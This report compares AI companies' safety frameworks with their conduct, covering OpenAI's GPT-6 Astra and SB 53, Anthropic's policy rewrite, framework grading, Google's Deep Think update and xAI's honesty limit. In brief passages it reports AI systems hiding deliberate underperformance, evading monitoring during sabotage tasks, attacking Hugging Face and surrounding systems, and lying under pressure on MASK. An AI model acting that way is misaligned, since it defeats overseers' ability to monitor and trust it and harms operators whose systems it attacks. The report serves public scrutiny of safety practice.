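The Midas Project's next complaint was about the new document. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. None of their system cards gave a tier for any of the four risks.

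Forlini describes the framework as a commitment to assign every model a tier in all four categories, with different safeguards for each tier. That goes further than what OpenAI wrote. It has no tiers for manipulation, and the passages that bear on the complaint are these:

| Subject | What OpenAI commits to | Does it promise a published tier? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating risk | Use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | No |
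| Deciding whether to accept the risk | Review the tiers for each category | No, though a review should leave an internal record |
| Justifying the decision | Document why the risk is acceptable | No |
| Reporting on a model | Document the results of its assessments in a Model Report, and publish details in a system card or elsewhere at launch | Not expressly |

The last row is the Midas Project's best argument. In section 4 of the framework, OpenAI treats the Model Report required by the EU as the same thing as the transparency report required by California. The EU's version goes to a regulator, but California's is public and must summarise OpenAI's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. If OpenAI assigned Astra a tier for loss of control, the tier looks like one of those results. However, "details" does not mean every detail, and a summary can describe the tests and the conclusion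 without naming a tier.

So OpenAI did not clearly promise to publish tiers. A narrower and stronger complaint would be that it published no recognisable assessment of loss of control, a risk that both its framework and SB 53 cover. The Midas Project also makes this point, noting that the Preparedness Framework contains no such assessment.

The missing tier matters least for hacking, because OpenAI publicly rated Astra as Critical and readers can tell from comparing the two documents that this means tier 3. OpenAI had no tier to publish for manipulation.

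OpenAI gives readers evidence about loss of control but no conclusion. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes about fifty pages to how well the model follows its developers' intentions and how easily they can monitor it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises the results. Astra respected safety limits better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but was harder to monitor. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, it could hide deliberate underperformance, and it sometimes evaded monitoring during sabotage tasks.

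A tier 2 model in this category can "reliably" evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, and its work has an impact broadly equal to a human expert's. Astra's results could place it above or below that threshold. OpenAI has the full test records and is better placed than readers to decide, so stating a tier and the reasons for it would give readers information that the fifty pages lack.

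OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53 and that it shares its findings through system cards and frameworks. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices align with the law. OpenAI did not name a tier in either statement. Its clearest promise about publication is in the Preparedness Framework, where it commits to releasing capability evaluations for each tracked ability and its reasoning for a major deployment. Its promise in the newer document, which California can enforce, is vaguer.

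An investigator could test OpenAI's conduct without deciding what "details" means. OpenAI wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting a risk, so the investigator could ask for its record of that review for Astra. A dated assessment of loss of control would show that staff had used the framework but left the result out of the card. If no assessment existed, OpenAI would have to argue that using the tiers had not been appropriate or practicable.

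Adding a tier later would be easy, since OpenAI (2026) has already amended the web version of Astra's card twice. In September it noted that it had updated some alignment evaluations, and later that month it added an appendix on always-on agents built with Astra.

The framework also has rules for when to update a Model Report. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will revise the report if new training, new uses or a serious incident undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. Every six months it will also consider whether the reports on its most capable models need an update, but it can skip this if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Astra about two months apart, so the six-month review may rarely cover its newest model. That would make the rule about changed circumstances more important, and that rule depends on OpenAI noticing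 the change.

### How the Critical rating affected Astra

Despite both disputes, there is evidence that OpenAI's ratings affect its work, and the strongest comes from August 2026. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements.

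According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold eleven days after the pause began. OpenAI also reported that meeting its new security standards had brought great cost and delays to its research.

The rating was not the only cause of the summer's delays. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. The company cited both the attack and the possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down. The 7 August pause is better evidence of the rating's own effect, because Astra was not involved in the attack and OpenAI acted within a day of its new assessment.

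Still, the Preparedness Framework seems to have required more than OpenAI did. Under its Critical row, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified a Critical standard, but it stopped only the work that fell short of the new requirements and let other work on Astra continue. OpenAI could answer that those requirements were the Critical standard, or that failing to rule out a level is different from finding that a model has reached it. The second answer would fit poorly with OpenAI's practice of treating a model as having crossed the threshold when it can't rule that out.

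OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI then rated and released Astra under the existing framework. It had not promised to update the framework first, but without the update, outsiders had no published Critical standard against which to check the safeguards.

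OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September and described the evidence for it. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently published flaws. Experts also tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws. This test was needed because the Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws, which a test of known ones cannot fully measure.

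OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that customers could use it for defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security flaws, but that OpenAI blocked tasks such as writing exploits. The company planned to allow advanced security work first for a small group of testers and later for trusted users. The rating therefore delayed the release and limited what most customers could do with the model.

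To justify the release, OpenAI published some results for its safeguards. In tests that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. In the tests that simulated the original conditions, without the safeguards used in normal operation, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did.

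These results show an improvement, but readers cannot tell whether it was enough. Under the Preparedness Framework, staff are supposed to choose a threshold for how well each safeguard must work. OpenAI's post does not give the threshold for refusals, so 91.5% might have passed comfortably or narrowly. OpenAI relies on other protections when a refusal fails, and the internal Safeguards Report may explain how much each contributes.

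Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which had good reason to want to appear careful after the attack. Outsiders could see the release date and the limits on customers, but not which internal jobs stopped or what the Safety Advisory Group advised. Even so, OpenAI accepted a visible commercial cost that a purely ceremonial document would not have imposed.

### Safety cases before training continues

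In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run could continue. This requirement would apply earlier than most of those in its frameworks. A High rating mainly restricts deployment, and by then the model may have spent months using tools in training and tests.

OpenAI has since put at least part of the idea into practice. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI also said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

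A safety case for training is harder to write than one for a finished model, because the model will have changed by the end of the run. Suppose a developer divides a run into four stages and requires a new safety case before each. Before stage three, staff can test the model produced by stage two and study smaller models trained in a similar way, but they still have to predict what stage three will add. The safety case should include a limit on that prediction, such as a score on a hacking test at which staff must stop and write a new case. Otherwise, the model could become more capable than the safety case assumed while the run continued.

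OpenAI's August decisions resembled this procedure. While its largest run was on hold, the company trained and tested models on a smaller scale to see how they behaved and whether its safeguards worked. It restarted the run after putting new safety requirements in place. A formal safety case would add a written argument that someone could challenge, instead of leaving the reasons spread across test results and meetings.

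If a training run stopped unless the reviewers approved it, this gate would be stronger than the Nimrod safety case, which grounded no aircraft. But stopping a large run is expensive, and the staff who write the safety case would know that, so they would be under pressure to explain a problem away, which is the first of Kelly's traps.

The reviewers would therefore need the authority to refuse. In November OpenAI wrote that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. The word "may" leaves open whether the group sees every safety case. A useful rule would require the group to review any run that could produce a Critical model, and any disagreement to be recorded before the run resumes.

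Whether California can enforce the promise also depends on where OpenAI puts it. The company appears not to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by mid-November. The Frontier Governance Framework seems not to have changed much either. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policies, detected an update to its web page in early September, but only links to related articles changed. OpenAI has undertaken to keep that framework in line with its procedures. If OpenAI added a duty to stop any training run that lacks an approved safety case, California could penalise the company for continuing such a run. A blog post describing the same practice would not create that duty under SB 53.

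## Anthropic: a voluntary policy and a separate legal framework

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has one framework for its own use and another for regulators. The Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023 and is voluntary. The Frontier Compliance Framework appeared in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy and dropped its best-known promise, to pause if its safeguards fell short. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) explains why he led the rewrite and how the old promise had affected the company's judgement of its own models.

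### Thresholds and safeguards before 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, summarizes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards keep the risks below acceptable levels.

To apply this, Anthropic set capability thresholds and tied them to sets of required safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons needed ASL-3, which included filters against misuse and stronger protection for the model's weights. Higher thresholds covered substantial help to a state's weapons programme and AI that dramatically sped up AI research. Anthropic gave few details of the safeguards for these higher thresholds, but people generally understood the safeguards to include protecting the weights from state-backed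 thieves. If a model reached a threshold before the required safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to hold back.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, and Karnofsky considers the resulting protection against misuse a partial success. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, largely because the policy required them. Other staff had to build the filters into the company's products, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and get partners that sell access to the models to run the same filters. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether it was worth all the effort. He is not a neutral source, since the policy was his main job, but he describes specific work that would not have happened if the policy had been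 merely ceremonial.

The security half of ASL-3 was less clear. Some employees thought it was meant to stop even technical colleagues with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others thought the standard was lower. Anthropic settled this in the month it activated ASL-3 by amending the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. It argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting round the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. That is plausible when the concern is novices making weapons. But Anthropic, like OpenAI with GPT-5.3-Codex, clarified a requirement in its own favour at about the time it had to meet it.

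### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The old policy combined advice on how to keep AI safe worldwide, an assessment of Anthropic's own risks, and a plan for reducing them. Anthropic now handles these separately.

| Part | What it contains | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations for the industry | What any frontier developer should be able to show once its models reach a threshold | To promote them, but not to follow them alone |
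| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy | To report openly on whether it meets them |
| Risk Report | What the models can do, how the safeguards work, what risk remains and why the benefits justify it | To publish one every three to six months |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, makes recommendations for the industry that can differ considerably from the company's own plan. One threshold concerns models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic recommends that the industry secure such models at roughly the fourth of the five levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. The company itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

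The Roadmap is meant to create the pressure that the pause once did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic says falling short would "reflect poorly" on it, but that the goals are not hard commitments. By April, Anthropic had met two of the goals by launching several ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Starting a project is much easier than achieving its aims, so these early results reveal little about whether the Roadmap works.

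An appendix still contains a conditional promise to delay "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose contribution to research plausibly explains a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make that argument and its own protection is worse. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

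In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if it stopped development while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's similar argument that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky puts more weight on flaws in the old policy's design.

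### Pressure to find that a model was safe

Karnofsky had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He hoped the policies would make companies work urgently on safeguards. He says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal and that METR had suggested an escape clause for companies whose competitors rushed ahead.

Preparing for the thresholds above ASL-3 had the wrong effect. Anthropic's leaders thought a model had a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to secure the weights against states by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company.

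Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would have persuaded anyone else to stop. There is a wide range of cases in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot show that it is high either. Anthropic had been in this position since activating ASL-3. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial whose results it had not yet published, it still lacked compelling evidence that novices could do serious harm with its models. Karnofsky feared that outsiders would see a pause on such evidence as a false alarm.

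So he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

This is one insider's account, and it supports a change he had wanted for about a year. It doesn't identify any altered test results. But he had little reason to invent a weakness in his own company's judgement, and his account fits the incentive that any developer has to choose a low tier when it sets its own. The burdens that create this incentive are also the reason a high tier changes anyone's behaviour. If a company removes them, staff can assess the model more honestly, but the assessment may have little effect. If the burdens remain, an honest assessment probably requires someone else to assign the tier, or at least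 to have the power to reject the developer's choice, as the FDA can when a device maker chooses Basic Documentation.

Anthropic also faces this problem. If it finds that a model is "highly capable", the delay commitments can apply, and it must obtain an outside review of any significantly redacted Risk Report on the model. Anthropic has revised the definition of "highly capable" twice since February. The July revision concerns the test for a doubling of progress. If developers normally increase the effective scale of their models ninefold in a year, doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). If progress would have slowed to a threefold increase without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold, they have doubled the pace that people could manage alone. This test is still not met, because progress is no faster than before.

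Anthropic explains that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady trend could simply continue. This definition is reasonable, but it means Anthropic could rely heavily on AI for its research without reaching the threshold, as long as its models could not replace the whole research staff. An outside body might have chosen the same definition, but unlike Anthropic, it would not have faced the consequences of a stricter one.

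### The critics' answer

Many critics accepted that a pause might be unwise but objected to how Anthropic had treated its promise. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Another said people had made career decisions because of it. They had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the link between a dangerous capability and a pause.

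Karnofsky replied that a completely new kind of policy was always likely to change fundamentally. He also asked for specific examples of who had promised what, and of decisions people had based on those promises. The published text supports both sides. Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the policy, including when other developers did not make similar commitments, but a reader of the policy's opening sentence would not have guessed that the commitment depended on what competitors did. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause alone.

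In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a company must answer for breaking a promise, and for making one it was bound to break, even if breaking it is right. He also wrote that essentially nobody wanted Anthropic to carry out a senseless pause just because it had promised to.

Critics can also accept Karnofsky's account that the company felt pressure to misjudge its models, but argue that it could have kept the pause and let somebody else decide when it applied. Gallagher would also stop companies from writing the standards. She points to financial accounting, where a specialist non-profit writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision.

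Anthropic agrees with much of this. Its current policy says that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. The dispute is mainly about what a company should do while no third party has that role. Karnofsky thinks detailed reports will pressure competitors to publish good ones, although he concedes that nothing in the new policy forces a company to write a good report. One commenter wanted Anthropic to campaign openly for a pause instead of treating the lack of political will as fixed. Another replied that publishing risks and encouraging outside evaluation were already ways to build support for regulation.

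### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic outlined the new framework on 19 December. Anthropic says the framework covers hacking, AI sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also describes how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. The framework and the voluntary policy compare as follows on chemical and biological weapons.

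| | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Significant help to people with basic technical training; or the ability to replace scarce experts in developing new weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
| Safeguards | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more uses at the higher threshold | An approach to mitigation, but no binding safeguards attached to the tiers, according to the Midas Project |
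| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board and a separate trust in some cases | Anthropic; SB 53 requires no outside approval before release |
| Penalty under SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The Midas Project, the watchdog that also accused OpenAI, calls the legal document significantly thinner than the voluntary one. Gallagher gives the group's argument that California can enforce only Anthropic's vague commitments, because the company put the detailed ones in the voluntary document. She adds that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the compliance framework, because the company designed it to be easy to pass.

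The charge is about safeguards. The legal framework covers more kinds of risk than the voluntary policy, which in version 3.4 has no threshold for hacking or for radiological or nuclear weapons. But the voluntary promise to maintain ASL-3 protections is specific enough for an investigator to test. If the Midas Project's description of the legal framework is right, Anthropic could violate the voluntary policy by weakening its filters against weapons requests and still comply with the legal framework.

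Anthropic says it keeps two documents because they have different purposes. The compliance framework addresses SB 53 and other legal requirements, and the voluntary policy sets out what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. The voluntary policy also uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, for threats such as human extinction, while the compliance framework uses the statutory definition. These are good reasons to keep experimental goals out of a legal document, but they don't explain why a safeguard that Anthropic already uses and has promised to maintain could not appear in both.

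When Anthropic published the framework, it wrote that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning such commitments as competition intensified. Two months later it dropped its commitment to pause, openly and with a long explanation. SB 53 did not apply to the change because the commitment was in the voluntary policy. If it had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could still have removed it, but California could have enforced it until then.

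### What an outsider can check

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, shows a limit of outside checking. The policy then had a threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, the company had to identify in writing the main ways the model might pursue goals of its own and explain how it had reduced the danger. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

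A reader can compare this conclusion with the wording of the threshold and see that Anthropic found the case difficult, but cannot repeat a subjective assessment as a researcher might repeat a test. Anthropic partly compensated by publishing a version of its Sabotage Risk Report on Opus 4.6. It had promised such reports for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached the threshold. This commitment weakens the incentive Karnofsky described, because a company that must write the report in any case saves no work by choosing the lower tier.

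Risk Reports extend the same idea to all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and to some that it uses only internally. For each threat, the company must describe the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and say whether it thinks a model has crossed the relevant threshold. Some readers can verify more of this information than others.

| Reader | Version of the Risk Report |
|---|---|
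| The public | Redacted, with each redaction disclosed |
| Staff with regular clearance | Minimally redacted |
| At least 200 employees | Unredacted |
| Outside reviewers, when Anthropic uses them | Redacted only where the law or the company's legal rights require it |

Until July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the unredacted report. Anthropic narrowed the group because it was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive. Two hundred informed employees are still a considerable check, since any of them could notice if the public version left out something important.

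Outsiders can test some safeguards without seeing the report. If the usage rules or a bug bounty allow it, a researcher with an ordinary account can check whether the filters block a dangerous request and whether some trick gets around them. That account does not let the researcher check whether a thief could copy the weights, or how closely staff monitor a model that Anthropic uses only internally.

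The rules for outside reviewers are stricter than those in many audits. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the organisation should not depend on companies like Anthropic for its survival. Reviewers may publish their criticisms as long as they don't disclose confidential details. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint members of Anthropic's board, must approve the choice of reviewers. But a review is mandatory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, or if the trust requests one.

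Under the current timing, outside reviewers can expose a bad decision but cannot stop it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the trust. Anthropic then has a week to send it to the reviewers and gives them 30 days to comment publicly, so the company may already have decided what to do. Anthropic says it will try to complete outside reviews before the board and the trust consider the report, and may require this later. It need not publish a Risk Report with each new model, but it must publish a separate analysis if a release is significantly more capable than the models whose risks it has already analysed.

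### Departures that Anthropic reported

Anthropic has disclosed some of its own failures to follow the policy. In October 2024, after its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported four:

- It completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks named in the policy for testing autonomy, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first.
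- Some tests did not use basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the required safety buffer, which was meant to show that a model six times larger would still be below the threshold.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The late tests probably did, and the company said the extra days had improved them. Weak testing technique is more serious, because a test that doesn't draw out a model's full ability can lead to the model being placed in too low a tier. Staff had recorded this limitation in an internal Capability Report, so the records were accurate, but outsiders had to wait for the company to disclose it.

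Anthropic responded mostly by changing the rules. It extended the testing interval to six months, clarified the ambiguous wording about autonomy and replaced the numerical buffer with a more general requirement. The exception was the weak techniques, where it mainly changed its practice by tracking the gaps systematically. Anthropic had good reasons to change some of the old rules. It found that quarterly deadlines had made teams rush their tests, and it had no reliable method for predicting a sixfold buffer. Rewriting an unworkable rule keeps the document consistent with the work, but it can also stop a practice from counting as a failure without making it any safer. Readers can tell which has happened only if the company publishes the old rule, the departure from it and the reason for the change, as Anthropic did here.

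In February 2026 Anthropic made it easier for staff to report departures from the policy by adding reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might break it. Anthropic must investigate reports, protect the people who make them and update the board every quarter. About once a year, it must commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, though not of whether its safety decisions were right. If an investigation confirms a violation with a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly tell the board and "may" tell the public.

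## Promises and conduct compared across AI companies

Anthropic reported some of its own departures from its policy. When a company doesn't do this, outsiders have to work out for themselves whether it kept its promises. They need to measure how good the company's framework is on paper separately from whether the company followed it, because a company that promises nothing specific will get a low grade for its framework but will hardly ever break it.

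### Grading the frameworks on paper

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They did the work at SaferAI, which had rated such frameworks before. They used 65 weighted criteria from a risk management model that combines practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power with newer practice in AI. For each of the 780 company-criterion pairs, they published a score, the passage it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that disputes its grade can point to the exact judgement it thinks is wrong.

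The criteria fall into four groups. Risk identification means finding the ways a model could do harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that a model exceeds it. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them.

| Group | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
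| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve companies for every criterion. Suppose there were only two equally weighted criteria. One company scores 75% and 0%, and another scores 25% and 50%. Both average 37.5%, but a company that adopted the better practice on each criterion would score 62.5%.

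Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The gap between the median and the peer ceiling was widest in governance. Anthropic scored 75% for describing an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. These gaps should be among the easiest to close, because other industries have had risk officers and auditors for decades. In risk analysis, even a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the methods it would need are still in development.

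The frameworks lack many details that would make it easier to tell whether a company had kept its promises. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Most companies use phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

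The grades depend on the criteria. Siméon Campos, one of the graders, also led the work on the risk management model behind them, and someone who thinks aviation is a poor guide to AI would grade the companies differently. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They argue that higher scores are feasible because each practice in the peer ceiling already exists somewhere, though no company has yet shown that it can follow all of them at once.

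The study also lists three limitations: the scoring involves subjective judgement, it records whether a commitment is present but not how good it is, and documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. Because of the last limitation, a company gets no credit for an effective risk officer its framework doesn't mention, but does get credit for describing one whose advice is ignored. Grades also go out of date quickly. Anthropic rewrote its policy about two months after the study.

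### Promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) concerns eight commitments that the White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023. Seven companies signed in July and eight more in September. They promised to make sure their products were safe before release, keep their systems secure and earn the public's trust. The commitments were to last until regulations covering the same issues took effect.

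Anyone checking these promises must first decide which models they cover. The July version applied to generative models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time, so a company could argue that a model slightly behind the best was not covered. The White House changed that definition for the September signatories. Some promises are also much easier to check than others. For example, anyone can see that a safety report is missing.

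Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) described as an apparent violation of Google's promises to the US government and international bodies. A spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that the company had run its evaluations before the release and that a fuller report was "forthcoming", but Google still had not published the card a week later. OpenAI also published the system card for Deep Research, its online research tool, weeks after releasing the tool.

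If Google's account is right, it tested the model before release and only the report was late, which is a smaller failure than releasing an untested model. But until the report appeared, people using Gemini 2.5 Pro had only the spokesperson's word that the tests had taken place.

### Google's update to Deep Think

A year later, the dispute was about whether Google had to assess a model again. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as an optional setting that improves the model's performance on complex problems. Google released an updated version of Deep Think on 12 February 2026. According to Gallagher, it scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google published capability results for the update, including a gold-medal standard on the theory problems of the International Chemistry Olympiad (Google DeepMind,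 *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*, 2026), but published no system card with them.

In version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), then in force, Google promised a risk assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. It promised another for later versions of the model if they had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", which it would determine using capability tests, including automated benchmarks.

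The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. Google later added that additional safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google's corrected position was that it did not think the improvement triggered the framework's requirements, but it had tested the update anyway and would share the results soon.

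The benchmark scores make that interpretation hard to accept, although they overstate the change. They compare the updated Deep Think with Gemini 3 Pro, so part of the gain probably comes from the Deep Think setting rather than the update. A gain on abstract puzzles also doesn't necessarily make a model more useful to someone building a weapon. But the trigger for an assessment was a material increase in performance, whether or not the increase was dangerous. Google could point to a sentence in its framework that allows it to skip steps of an assessment when an earlier one is still appropriate, but that sentence only allows a shorter assessment.

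About a week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation under the framework, "focusing on Deep Think mode". The model stayed below all the critical capability levels, the points at which Google thinks a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. It did reach the lower alert threshold for hacking, as Gemini 3 Pro had.

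Even so, some of its abilities had changed considerably. In Deep Think mode, it cut one training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness (whether a model can work out facts about its own circumstances) that no other model had consistently solved. If the February update had similar abilities, the old evaluation would have described it poorly.

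Whether it did depends on which model Deep Think was running on. Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, reports that the upgraded Deep Think was the technical basis for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher concludes that the update seems to have run on an entirely new model, but this is slightly overstated, because Google's card describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as based on Gemini 3 Pro. Google's first reply may therefore have been loosely true but still misleading.

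The February results suggest that the update was not dangerous by Google's own standards, but they don't show whether Google knew this on 12 February. Dated test logs would settle that question. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected to the incentive created when companies that disclose risks attract scrutiny and those that publish nothing avoid it.

In April, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) began requiring a full assessment of an updated model only if its capabilities have materially increased and Google also believes the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The older version gave the second condition only as the reason for the rule. There is no evidence that the dispute led to the change.

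The new rule makes engineering sense, since a model that has only become better at puzzles may not need another round of weapons tests. It is also much harder for outsiders to apply, because they could compare the old trigger with published scores but cannot see what Google believes. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the revision, is more favourable. It describes the new version as clearer about when and how Google reassesses its models, and it welcomes stronger security standards.

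### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, adopted a rule that was much easier to check. It uses MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model lies under pressure. The tester first gives the model a reason to lie, for example by asking it to write publicity for a company that wants to hide a fault in its product. The tester then asks the model separately what it believes about the product. The answer counts as a lie if the model's beliefs are consistent and its answer under pressure explicitly contradicts them. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model lies.

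In its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) set a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" as its criterion for deployment. This limit, one of its measures against losing control of a model, was lenient, since a model could lie on 49% of the questions and still pass. Grok 4, the company's main model at the time, had a rate of 43%.

Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI released the model anyway, explaining that it did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". The company suggested that the rate might be partly due to its safety training, which had taught the model to answer every question that did not show a clear intent to do something prohibited. It also said the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields.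 Grok Code Fast 1 solved 22.5% of the hacking challenges in the CyBench benchmark, compared with 43% for Grok 4.

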